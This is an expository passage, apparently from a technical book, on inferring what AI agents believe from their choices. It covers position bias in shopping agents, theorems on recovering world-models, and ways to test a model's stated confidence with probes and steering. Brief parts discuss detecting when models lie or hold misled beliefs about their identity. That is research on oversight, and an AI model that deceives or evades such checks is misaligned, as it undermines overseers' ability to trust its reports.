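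Position effects persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain text list, so difficulty seeing the page can't fully explain them. With the list, Claude Sonnet 4's odds of choosing an item were 7.5 times as high for an item in first place as for one in eighth, while Gemini 2.5 Flash most favoured the item in third place. The effect can also change between versions of a model. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row, while the preview version it replaced had slightly disfavoured it. On a poster for a later version of the study, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and still report position effects that differ between models.

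In simpler trials in the same shop, agents failed in every way described at the start of this section except not seeing the product at all. The eight listings were identical except that one had a slightly lower price or higher rating. When one listing's rating was 0.1 higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it 72 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29 per cent of the time. In their written explanations, some agents misread the listings as all the same. Others identified the best listing but chose another without giving a reason. Others gave a reason, for example that the lower price must be a display error; these agents had read the page correctly but drawn a strange conclusion from it.

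Cherep and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 17 models and more than 80,000 trials. An agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to put one product in the cart. The experimenters used 50 pairs of products and added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one page, the other or neither. They then repeated the trials with pairs that had equal ratings, and again with pairs that had equal ratings and prices.

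GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it came first, and neither ratings nor prices noticeably affected its choice. An agent that adds a product to the cart without opening the second tab has never seen the alternative, so researchers could look for the cause in the action log. When ratings and prices were equal, most models favoured the second product, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 51 points, but GPT-5 had no significant preference for either position.

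Thirty people made the same choices, and their shifts were between 4 and 10 points. The comparison with the agents is imperfect because, with so few people, only the effect of the added lines was statistically significant, and they saw only the original pairs, where position effects were weaker for most models too. Some of the agents' largest shifts were also reasonable. Llama 4 Maverick was 93 points more likely to pick the cheaper of two products with equal ratings, which is what most buyers would want. When two products match on rating and price, picking by position does the buyer little harm, although one of the sellers loses a sale.

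In later experiments, Buecheler and colleagues measured how large a price difference it takes to offset the advantage of being listed first. Over 113,472 trials with seven models, they showed two product cards in a single prompt and raised the price of one in steps. GPT-4o chose the first card in 56 per cent of trials overall, and in about 65 per cent where the descriptions gave it little basis for choosing. When the products were identical and had the same price, every model almost always chose the first. For the price-sensitive models, that advantage disappeared once the first product cost about 3 per cent more. The price increase needed was 14 per cent for GPT-4o mini and more than 80 per cent for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B.

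GPT-4o leans towards the first of two cards in one prompt, but in the browser experiment it leaned towards the second of two tabs, by 40 points when ratings and prices were equal. It therefore has no general preference for whatever comes first, and we can't assume that a result from one interface holds in another.

### Taking the first offer

Offers in a negotiation arrive one at a time, unlike products listed together on a shop's page, so an agent that decides early never sees the rest. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, regardless of their position in the search results. But every model favoured the first offer to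 arrive, which won between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, while the third offer's share was usually close to zero.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no noticeable preference for a place in the list, but in some conditions it showed a 100 per cent preference for the first offer to arrive. In those runs it paid without waiting to compare offers. Logging the time of each payment would show which offers had reached the agent by then. Accepting the first good offer is close to Simon's satisficing, and it can be sensible when later offers are unlikely to be better or waiting has significant drawbacks.

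Another experiment in the same market suggests that agents lose value when they consider their options badly. The researchers lengthened the list of search results from three businesses to a hundred and measured customers' gain, which is the value of a satisfied request minus the price paid. The gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent that weighed everything correctly would lose nothing but time from a longer list that still contained the original three. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better as a result, so bringing more options to an agent's notice does not ensure that it weighs them.

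### Misperception or learned preference

An agent might prefer products at the top of a page for several reasons. It may read the lower products badly. It may have learned that shops list their best products first, in which case it is reasonable to use position as evidence. Or training may have left it with a habit of choosing certain positions regardless of which products are there.

Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, designed an experiment that can tell some of these apart. They gave vision-language models, which take images as well as text, pictures of a shelf unit with four shelves and twelve products, each with a letter from A to L. Over twelve arrangements every product stood once in every position. The letters ran in reading order, in reverse or at random, so the letter, the position and the product varied separately. The statistical model adds up their effects:

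P(option) ∝ exp(letter effect + position effect + product effect)

Kim and colleagues also asked the models to find a named product, or one with a stated price, and give its letter. The three commercial models, Qwen3.8-Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, answered correctly 93 to 100 per cent of the time and read the bottom shelf about as well as the top one. Yet when the models had to choose a product, placing it on the top shelf instead of the bottom one multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.9 to 3.3, compared with about 1.1 for people choosing from shelf photographs. Labelling a product A multiplied its odds by 2.3 to 8.8.

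For these models, a learned habit of answering is the best explanation, since these results count against both poor reading and a sensible inference from shelf height. When Kim and colleagues turned the picture upside down, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 favoured the physical bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image. When the shelves came as four separate images in random order, the advantage moved to whichever came first. A letter that the experimenter assigned at random also gives no information about a product.

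An agent that can read a label when asked may not have read it when choosing, but its choices can help to show whether it did. A model that abandons the first product when it becomes 3 per cent more expensive must have read both prices, so it was using position mainly to break a tie. Kim and colleagues found something similar when only one product met a stated need. The commercial models picked that product on 90 to 96 per cent of shelves, regardless of its position. A model that keeps choosing the first product at almost any price might not have read the second, or might not care about price. Giving it a strict budget would help to distinguish these explanations.

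In the reading test, a small open model, LFM2.5-VL 0.45B, found the named product only 25 per cent of the time, so its apparent preferences cannot mean much until it reads better.

In the experiments by Allouah and colleagues, a model could more reasonably infer quality from a product's position, since real shops do rank their products. The researchers told the models not to be influenced by position, but not that the order was random, so a model that took the order as evidence of quality had no reason to drop that belief. Telling the models that the products had been shuffled would be a better test, because a preference for certain positions should then disappear if it came from that belief and persist if it was a habit.

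### A car that misread a collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and braked to a stop. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise, which published the report in January 2024. Exponent found that the car's software had classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact, which is sensible after a minor knock from another vehicle. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them as part of a person.

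An engineer who looked only at a log of the camera images might conclude that the car had the crucial fact, but a log of the planner's inputs would show that the planner never received it. Engineers therefore need a record of each stage in which software turns observations into a description of the scene, since the fault may lie between two stages.

Pulling over was right only if the classification was certain. Even a small chance that someone was under the car would have favoured staying put, just as a small chance of a link favours inspecting the folder. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The car misclassified the collision, then treated the most likely classification as certain when it acted.

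## Inferring an agent's beliefs from its behaviour

Exponent could find out how the Cruise car had classified the collision because classification was a separate step in the software. A coding agent has no separate record of how likely it thinks a folder is to be a link. A developer can ask the agent for this probability (the next section discusses how far to trust the answer) or infer it from the agent's choices.

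Levine illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two treatments for a patient. A hidden condition determines which one works, and the agent's score depends on curing the patient. The tester sets the odds of the condition, tells the agent what they are and watches which treatment it picks. Suppose treatment A can cure only patients who have the condition and B only patients who don't. The agent picks B when the condition is rare and switches to A once the odds reach 40 per cent. At that point the two treatments must be equally good by its own reckoning:

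0.4 × (cure rate of A) = 0.6 × (cure rate of B)

The agent therefore behaves as if A's cure rate were 1.5 times B's. One switch gives one equation, so it determines the ratio of the two rates but not the rates themselves. If the tester already knows that the agent puts B's rate at 60 per cent, the tester can infer that the agent puts A's at 90 per cent.

The same method works on the cleanup example if the tester varies the stakes instead of the odds. If L is the loss from destroying the originals, the agent switches to inspecting when its belief equals 2/L. An agent that starts inspecting when L reaches 2,000 is acting on a belief of 0.001, and one that starts at about 667 is acting on a belief of 0.003. Both inferences assume that the agent accepts the stated loss and acts on what it believes.

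### Recovering a world-model from a policy

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turned the switching trick into a theorem. A causal model predicts what happens when someone changes a variable, as well as which variables are correlated. In the theorem, a tester makes many changes to an environment, such as fixing a variable or hiding an observation, and tells the agent about each one. If the agent's regret stays small after every change, anyone who knows its utility function can reconstruct an approximate causal model of whatever affects that utility. The reconstruction is exact when regret is zero, except in a few finely balanced environments, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret.

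Levine explains the idea with a thermostat, which will make a cold room colder if someone wires it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. A device that still worked after any such rewiring would have to keep track of what the wires do. However, the theorem applies only when the agent's decision does not alter the parts of the environment that determine its score. This condition fits a system that labels medical images but not a coding agent, whose commands change the files that its user will judge.

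Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) dropped this restriction in *General agents contain world models*, which gives the proof mentioned in the opening section. They call the agent's policy *goal-conditioned* because the agent's actions depend on the goal it is given. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its *depth* n is the number of sub-goals. The tester can also join sequences with "or", as in their example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

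The agent's *failure rate* δ is the largest fraction by which its probability of reaching a goal may fall short of the best possible policy's. If that policy would reach a goal with probability 0.9, an agent with δ = 0.2 must reach it with probability at least 0.72. The same limit applies to every goal up to depth n. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's training or internal design, and they don't require its choices to obey consistency axioms like Savage's.

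Suppose a tester wants to know the probability P that a robot's gripper picks up a cup at one attempt. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the robot an either-or goal about m attempts. It must either turn on a green light and then succeed at most k times, or turn on a red light and then succeed more than k times.
2. Record only which light it turns on. Nobody has to run the m attempts.
3. Start with k at zero and raise it by one each time, until the robot switches from red to green. Call that value k*.
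4. Estimate P as k*/m. (The published algorithm first subtracts a half from k*, which matters little when m is large.)

The procedure works because the robot has to make the same attempt every time, so it can't influence the number of successes. It can only decide which side of the goal is more likely to come true. With P = 0.7 and ten attempts, the chance of more than six successes is 65 per cent and the chance of more than seven is 38 per cent. A perfect robot therefore picks red at k = 6 and green at k = 7, which gives the correct estimate of 0.7. A robot with δ = 0.2 has to switch at the same point, because it may pick the less likely side only if that side is at least 0.8 times as likely as the other. Here the ratios are 0.54 at k = 6 and 0.62 at k = 7.

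Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for getting into position and acting and one for the result. With the choice of light, m attempts make a goal of depth n = 2m + 1. If P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most √(0.5/40), or about 0.11, at n = 51 (25 attempts), and at most √(0.5/160), or about 0.056, at n = 201 (100 attempts). Four times as many attempts therefore halve the limit on the error. Even an agent that usually fails must contain accurate information if it can handle long enough goals. With δ = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but at n = 401 the limit is again about 0.11.

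The bound is much less useful for rare events. An outcome with a true probability of 0.001, like the link in the cleanup example, will probably never happen in 100 attempts, so a capable agent already prefers "at most zero" and the tester's estimate is zero. Even a perfect agent would not give a different answer until the goal covered 693 attempts. For the bound to guarantee an error below 0.001 at δ = 0.2, the goal would have to cover about 1,250 attempts. The decision between deleting and inspecting depends on whether the agent's belief is above or below 0.002, so a tester can be unable to infer the belief that matters even when the agent is very competent at ordinary tasks.

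The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state, that the probabilities never change and that every state can be reached from every other. Deleting files that have no backup breaks the last assumption, because no action can restore them.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the algorithm still worked. However, these agents planned with explicit models, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model when an agent has one. The claim that other agents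 must have an implicit model depends on the proof.

Longer goals reduced the error only up to a point. For the agents with the most training, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, then stayed there up to depth 600. This is probably because the algorithm had recovered the agents' own models by depth 200, and the remaining error was in those models.

Explaining an agent's decision requires the agent's own model, including its mistakes. A robot that wrongly believes its gripper works nine times in ten will switch lights at k = 9 instead of 7. Richens and colleagues show that the algorithm returns this subjective model, with the same error bound, if the tester assumes that the agent comes within δ of the best probability of success *according to its own model*. Here δ limits the belief-action gap. If the real gap is larger than the tester assumed, the tester will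 wrongly attribute poor choices to strange beliefs.

In both versions, the recovered probabilities describe information that the policy contains. The theorem doesn't show where the agent stores this information or whether the agent uses it to plan.

### Short-sighted, random and partly blind agents

An agent that cares only about what happens at the next step needs to know which action is most likely to achieve its goal, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can perform perfectly on all goals that concern only the next step while its choices reveal nothing about any probability. For example, if two buttons are equally likely to open a door, pressing either one is optimal whether the door opens 1 per cent of the time or 99, so an observer can't infer the probability from the agent's choice.

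The agent in the treatment example also made one-step choices, but these revealed its beliefs because the tester changed the odds of the condition by known amounts and so had something to compare the agent's estimates with. The theorem about short-sighted agents assumes a fixed world in which each goal is either met or missed. A developer who can observe an agent only on short tasks should therefore vary the odds or the stakes.

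Richens and colleagues also assumed that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. When an agent chooses partly at random, the tester looks for the value of k at which the agent switches from favouring one first action to favouring the other. The failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent with δ = 0.5 could toss a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and 100 attempts, it is about 0.087, compared with 0.056 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

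A tester who sees only one sampled action per run must repeat every question to find out which action the agent favours. In September 2026, Levine listed the number of samples needed for the 2024 theorem as an open problem.

Cifuentes's result for partial observation holds, surprisingly, even when every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals are either-or. An agent that wanders at random will eventually get into position for each attempt, so it can meet these goals without knowing where it is. It needs knowledge only for its first action, when it decides which side is more likely. This depends on the goals referring to the true state, which means the agent may achieve one without being able to tell, and on there being no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the theorem false. If the goals referred only to observations,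 an agent could perform perfectly without knowing the true probabilities. For a coding agent, "lose no live files" is a goal about the true state, while "make the log report no errors" is about an observation, so success at the second reveals less about what the agent knows of the disk.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough when the agent sees the full state and doesn't randomise. The tester asks it to choose between betting on a run of successes and betting on a run of failures. Suppose a perfect agent prefers a bet on three failures in a row to a bet on one success, but prefers the bet on one success to a bet on four failures in a row. Then P is at most (1 − P)³ and at least (1 − P)⁴, so two questions are enough to place it between 0.276 and 0.318.

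### Why the goal has to be known

In all these results the tester knows what the agent is trying to achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine the case where the observer doesn't know this. They were writing about machines that learn human preferences by watching people, but the argument applies to any agent. They split an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all its biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function.

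An agent that deletes a folder in the cleanup example could fit any of these descriptions:

- It wants the folder cleared and the originals safe, thinks a link very unlikely, and picks the best action.
- It wants the exact opposite, with every pay-off reversed, and always picks the action that is worst by its own standards.
- It wants nothing, and follows a fixed habit.

All three can match the agent's behaviour in every possible situation, so further observation cannot tell them apart. The problem remains even if the observer has perfect knowledge of both the policy and the environment, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

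Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't help to identify its goals and biases. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and "it follows a fixed habit" adds almost nothing to that, while a sensible account of the agent's goals and particular biases adds more. The reversed agent is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs. This part of the argument is not a full proof, since program length depends on the programming language and they assume a "reasonable" one.

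Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer has to make assumptions about an agent's goals or rationality that can't come from observation. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and take this as a sign that humans already share such assumptions.

Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the goal. Their main theorem requires only that a tester can give an agent a goal and measure how often it succeeds. The tester would recover the correct probabilities even from an agent with reversed wants and a reversed planner, as long as it achieved the goals it was given. So the objection does not apply to recovering *true* probabilities from a competent agent.

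Uncertainty about an agent's goal makes its false beliefs harder to infer. If the robot switches at k = 9 when the true probability is 0.7, it may believe that the gripper works nine times in ten, or it may like turning on the red light. A tester can check for that preference by swapping the lights, just as shuffling products checks for a preference for certain positions. But no series of checks covers every hidden goal. Levine likewise concludes that behaviour alone cannot reveal both the goal and the world-model. Anyone who reports an inferred belief should therefore say which goal they assumed.

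### Predicting choices under changed conditions

Observers usually infer an agent's beliefs to predict what it will do in a new setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far this is possible with unlimited data from the old setting. They assume that the agent is *grounded* in the old setting, meaning that its world-model gives the true probabilities of what follows from each of its decisions there. This is a strong assumption, since some agents' beliefs stay wrong however much data they receive, as a later section explains. They also assume that the agent always makes the decision that is best according to its own beliefs.

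Many world-models can fit the old data equally well but make different predictions about the new setting. An agent is *weakly predictable* if at least one decision is a mistake under every such model, so the observer can rule it out. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

The main example is a medical agent that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure has two levels, also labelled 0 and 1. The table shows how often each result occurs when all patients receive the same treatment.

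| Blood pressure and outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, good outcome | 20% | 40% |
| Level 1, bad outcome | 20% | 0% |
| Level 0, good outcome | 20% | 20% |
| Level 0, bad outcome | 40% | 40% |

Treatment 1 is better here, with good outcomes for 60 per cent of patients, compared with 40 per cent for the alternative. Suppose the agent moves to a hospital where every patient also takes a drug that fixes blood pressure at level 1. An observer might expect it to keep choosing treatment 1, particularly since that treatment never failed in patients at level 1.

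The data do not justify this prediction. For the 40 per cent of patients who were at level 1 anyway, the drug changes nothing. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond at level 1, and they may differ from the first group in unrecorded ways. In one model that fits the data, they all do well on treatment 0 and badly on treatment 1, and in another they do the reverse. Treatment 1 could therefore succeed with 40 to 100 per cent of patients, and treatment 0 with 20 to 80 per cent.

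In the worst case for treatment 1, its success rate is 0.4 and treatment 0's is 0.8, so treatment 1 is worse by 0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, its success rate is 0.2 and treatment 1's is 1.0, so treatment 0 is worse by 0.8. Since either treatment may be worse than the other, the observer can't rule out either. The agent may be quite certain which treatment is better, but the observer doesn't know which model the agent has learned.

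The first theorem in Bellot and colleagues' paper gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when the change sets a variable to a known value z. If the agent has no further information about the individual patient, the condition reduces to a comparison of the worst case for one decision, d, with the best case for the other, d*:

P_d(good outcome and z) > P_d*(good outcome and z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

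The observer can rule out d* if and only if this holds for some alternative d. The term 1 − P_d*(z) is the share of cases in which the old data do not show what would happen at z. If the success rates at level 1 stayed at 100 per cent for treatment 1 and 50 per cent for treatment 0, the observer could rule out treatment 0 once more than two-thirds of patients had originally been at that level.

Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions one at a time. The table gives the lowest possible advantage of each treatment over the other, so the observer could rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's figure were above zero.

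| What the observer knows or assumes | Treatment 1 over treatment 0 | Treatment 0 over treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, and a drug that fixes blood pressure | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| As above, but the agent's probabilities may be off by 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| As in the first row, but the agent pursues a related goal of its own | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| An unknown change, after which 90% of patients are at level 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
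| An unknown change affecting blood pressure | −1 | −1 |

The figures in the second row come from random sampling, which can miss the most extreme cases. Direct calculation from the same data gives −0.6 and −0.9. The third row is a partial reply to Armstrong and Mindermann. If at least 90 per cent of the outcomes that are good by the official measure are also good by the agent's own measure, the range widens only a little. Without any assumption about how the two goals relate, both figures fall to −1 and the agent's past behaviour is no guide.

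In the last row, the extreme case, the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what. No amount of past behaviour then rules out any decision. Data on the new patients help in the fourth row, but not enough in this one. Bellot and colleagues point out that their bound for this case is not the tightest possible, so an agent may be more predictable than the bound implies.

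An agent may also ignore small differences in expected utility. To rule out a decision, the observer then has to show that the alternative is better by more than the agent would ignore, which makes prediction even harder.

Behaviour doesn't reveal some of an agent's beliefs even when nothing changes. One definition of fairness asks whether a person would have had the same outcome had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour is never enough to determine what it believes about this. If outcomes run from 0 to 1, the agent's possible beliefs about the difference in outcome always span a range of width 1 that includes zero.

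Knowledge of causes can narrow the range greatly. If the observer and the agent both knew that patients moved to level 1 by the drug respond just like patients already there, treatment 1 would succeed every time and treatment 0 half the time, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues show that a partial version of this assumption, which relies on one further measured variable, also narrows the range. The assumption is doubtful for blood pressure but quite safe for folders, because a link that a tester creates works like any other link. Without this assumption, a developer who had watched an agent on disks where one folder in a thousand was a link could predict almost nothing about its behaviour on a disk full of links.

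Observing the agent in several settings also helps, particularly settings that already include part of the change. If the agent is grounded in all of them, the observer can use whichever setting gives the tightest limit for each decision. For the coding agent, the observer would create a disposable copy of a project, fill it with links and record which commands the agent runs.

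## Asking an agent what it believes and testing the answer

Asking an agent what it believes is simpler than inferring the belief from its choices, which takes many trials and a known goal. A developer can show a coding agent a directory listing and ask how likely it is that a folder is a link, and the agent will give a number such as 0.001. But a language model can answer almost any question with a number, and that number may be unrelated to the command it types next. The developer therefore needs to know what would make the number count as a belief and how to test whether it does.

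### What would make the number a belief

Some philosophers treat beliefs as whatever best explains conduct, a view called interpretationism. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from a definition of this kind, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if its actions are close enough to what we would predict of a rational system that had them. On this view, a coding agent believes the chance of a link is 0.001 if its commands are those of a sensible agent with that belief, and nobody has to find the belief inside the system.

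*AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that a simple version of the view might imply that thermometers have beliefs, which is why some interpretationists add further conditions. Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist, argues that predictability is not enough, because strange enough beliefs and desires can explain any behaviour (as with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agent). The beliefs must also be ones that a reasonably rational agent would form with the same information.

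*AI Wellbeing* also quotes an estimate that most philosophers of mind probably hold a different view, representationalism, on which a belief is something inside the believer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, apply this view to language models for a practical reason. Experimenters can get honest probabilities from people by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. On the other hand, researchers who have a model's files can read and alter every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, and they set four criteria for calling it belief-like:

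- Accuracy: what researchers read from the state is mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer.
- Coherence: the readings agree when someone rewords, negates or combines sentences.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for every subject, from cities to arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it produces its output.

A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein also argued that language models do too little for anyone to work out their beliefs from behaviour. That argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is today, because agents now run commands and make purchases.

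Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could have beliefs even though it is trained only to predict text. They say that sceptics who doubt this confuse what training rewards with how the model succeeds. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, and they came to track the truth because doing so helped them reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, go further and argue that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. Another objection is that a model is like a library, whose texts have meaning only because people wrote them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show that this account can cover even newly generated text, but they think it is hard to apply when a model uses a new name to refer to something new.

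A developer can leave most of this dispute aside and ask only whether the number an agent reports is related to its decisions.

### Questioning the model

An agent's answer to a question about probability depends on the wording, but *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most benchmarks use only one wording. Small models may give no useful answer. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong, even though their internal states contain better information.

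Asking a model about its confidence, like asking about its options, can change what it does next. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), asking for a confidence score with each answer made models easier to talk out of their answers in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Here too, the tester should question a separate copy of the agent.

A separate copy needs the same context, however, because a prompt can change what a model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen, although it readily abandoned less plausible roles when told to stop role-playing. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about which model it was. They think questioning a model is often good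 enough if its answers stay the same when the questions are reworded, but not if the model is keeping up a lie.

### Training a probe

Researchers can use a probe to study what a model believes without relying on what it says it believes. As a language model processes a sentence, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at each step. A probe is a small separate program that learns to extract information from these activations. To build a truth probe, researchers run many true and false sentences through the model, record the activations and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. They can then apply it to a sentence without knowing whether the sentence is true. Probing requires access to the activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

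The main weakness is that a probe may learn something that coincides with truth in its training sentences, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a published probe whose training sentences contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) points out that style, topic and how often a claim appears in print can mislead a probe in the same way. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that a probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) analyses the case where the true answer is always the one the model has been instructed to give, so the probe cannot learn to distinguish truth from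 following instructions.

Later results are mixed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for Llama 3.3 70B that were trained on one of five kinds of true and false statement worked well on the others. But a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying ranked true statements above false ones only 28 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them. For medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and a new source of text caused probes to fail, while a change of register hardly affected them.

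Even a perfect truth probe would be the wrong tool for some purposes. Researchers train it on labels that mark what is true, but explaining a bad decision often requires finding out which falsehood the agent believed.

A successful reading also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. To test that, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether behaviour changes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this with Google's Gemma 3 27B, which answered multiple-choice questions and could decline to answer. They used the difference between its average activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions as a direction along which to shift its activations. The model normally declined 28.2 per cent of questions. Shifting its activations towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per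 cent, and shifting them towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent.

The direction clearly affects the decision, but it may partly encode declining itself as well as confidence in the answer, because Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions partly by how likely the model was to decline. They also found that in all four models they analysed, the confidence a model stated in a separate exchange helped to predict when it would decline, even after they accounted for its output probabilities. This suggests that the reported number may not be only text.

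### Two tests that do not require knowing the goal

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to check a model's stated probabilities against its decisions without looking inside the model or knowing its preferences. The method tests whether any roughly rational agent could actually believe the stated probability and still act as the model does.

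Their "roughly rational" agent is a *perturbed utility maximiser*. It sets its probabilities of choosing each action, q(a), so as to maximise:

Σ q(a) × EU(a) − C(q)

EU(a) is the expected utility of action a under the agent's own belief. C is a penalty that depends only on the choice probabilities. It must be strictly convex, which means that a blend of two different sets of choice probabilities always has a lower penalty than the average of their penalties. The agent therefore tends to favour better actions without always taking the best one. Examples include softmax choice and staying close to a default policy.

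The utilities may depend on the action and the true state but not on anything else the agent observes. Otherwise, a tester could explain any decision about a patient without referring to the agent's beliefs, by saying that the agent likes making that decision for patients of that description.

The first test is for *sufficiency*. Suppose a model judges whether patients are ill, and its stated probability really is the belief it acts on. A patient's details can then affect the decision only through that probability. Among patients with the same stated probability, the model is equally likely to choose a given action whether or not the patient is in fact ill. Knowing the action therefore adds nothing about the truth:

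P(ill | stated probability, action) = P(ill | stated probability)

In the following invented example, two agents each state a probability of 0.3 for the same 200 patients, of whom 80 are ill.

| Decision | Agent A: patients | Agent A: actually ill | Agent B: patients | Agent B: actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 50 | 20 (40%) | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| Healthy | 150 | 60 (40%) | 150 | 45 (30%) |

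Agent A passes, even though its 0.3 is too low, because the test does not require accurate beliefs. Agent B fails because its decisions help to distinguish ill patients from healthy ones, while its stated probability does not. One can measure the failure by how much knowing the decision improves a prediction of whether a patient is ill. Predicting 0.4 for every patient gives a mean squared error of 0.24. Predicting 0.7 or 0.3, depending on agent B's decision, lowers the error by 12.5 per cent, to 0.21.

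The second test, for *monotonicity*, asks whether choices shift consistently as the stated probability rises. If p is the probability of illness, the expected utility of an action is:

EU(a) = u(a, healthy) + p × d(a), where d(a) = u(a, ill) − u(a, healthy)

So d(a) measures how much better the action is for an ill patient than for a healthy one. Now take two beliefs, p and a higher one p′, with choice probabilities q and q′. The agent prefers q to q′ at p, and q′ to q at p′. Writing out these two preferences as inequalities and adding them makes the penalties cancel, which leaves:

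(p′ − p) × [Σ q′(a) d(a) − Σ q(a) d(a)] ≥ 0

Because p′ is higher than p, the average of d over the agent's choices cannot fall when the agent's belief rises. The tester does not know d, so a computer searches for a value between 0 and 1 for each action, with at least one action at 0 and at least one at 1, that makes this average rise from each group of cases to the next. The score is the smallest increase from one group to the next under the best values the computer finds. A score below zero means that the average falls somewhere whatever values are used.

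In this second invented example, two agents can diagnose a patient as ill, defer, or diagnose the patient as healthy. The figures are the percentage of times each agent chose each option, in that order.

| Stated probability of illness | Agent C: ill / defer / healthy | Agent D: ill / defer / healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 10 / 10 / 80 | 20 / 20 / 60 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 20 / 40 / 40 | 60 / 20 / 20 |
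| 0.5 to 0.75 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 20 / 60 / 20 |
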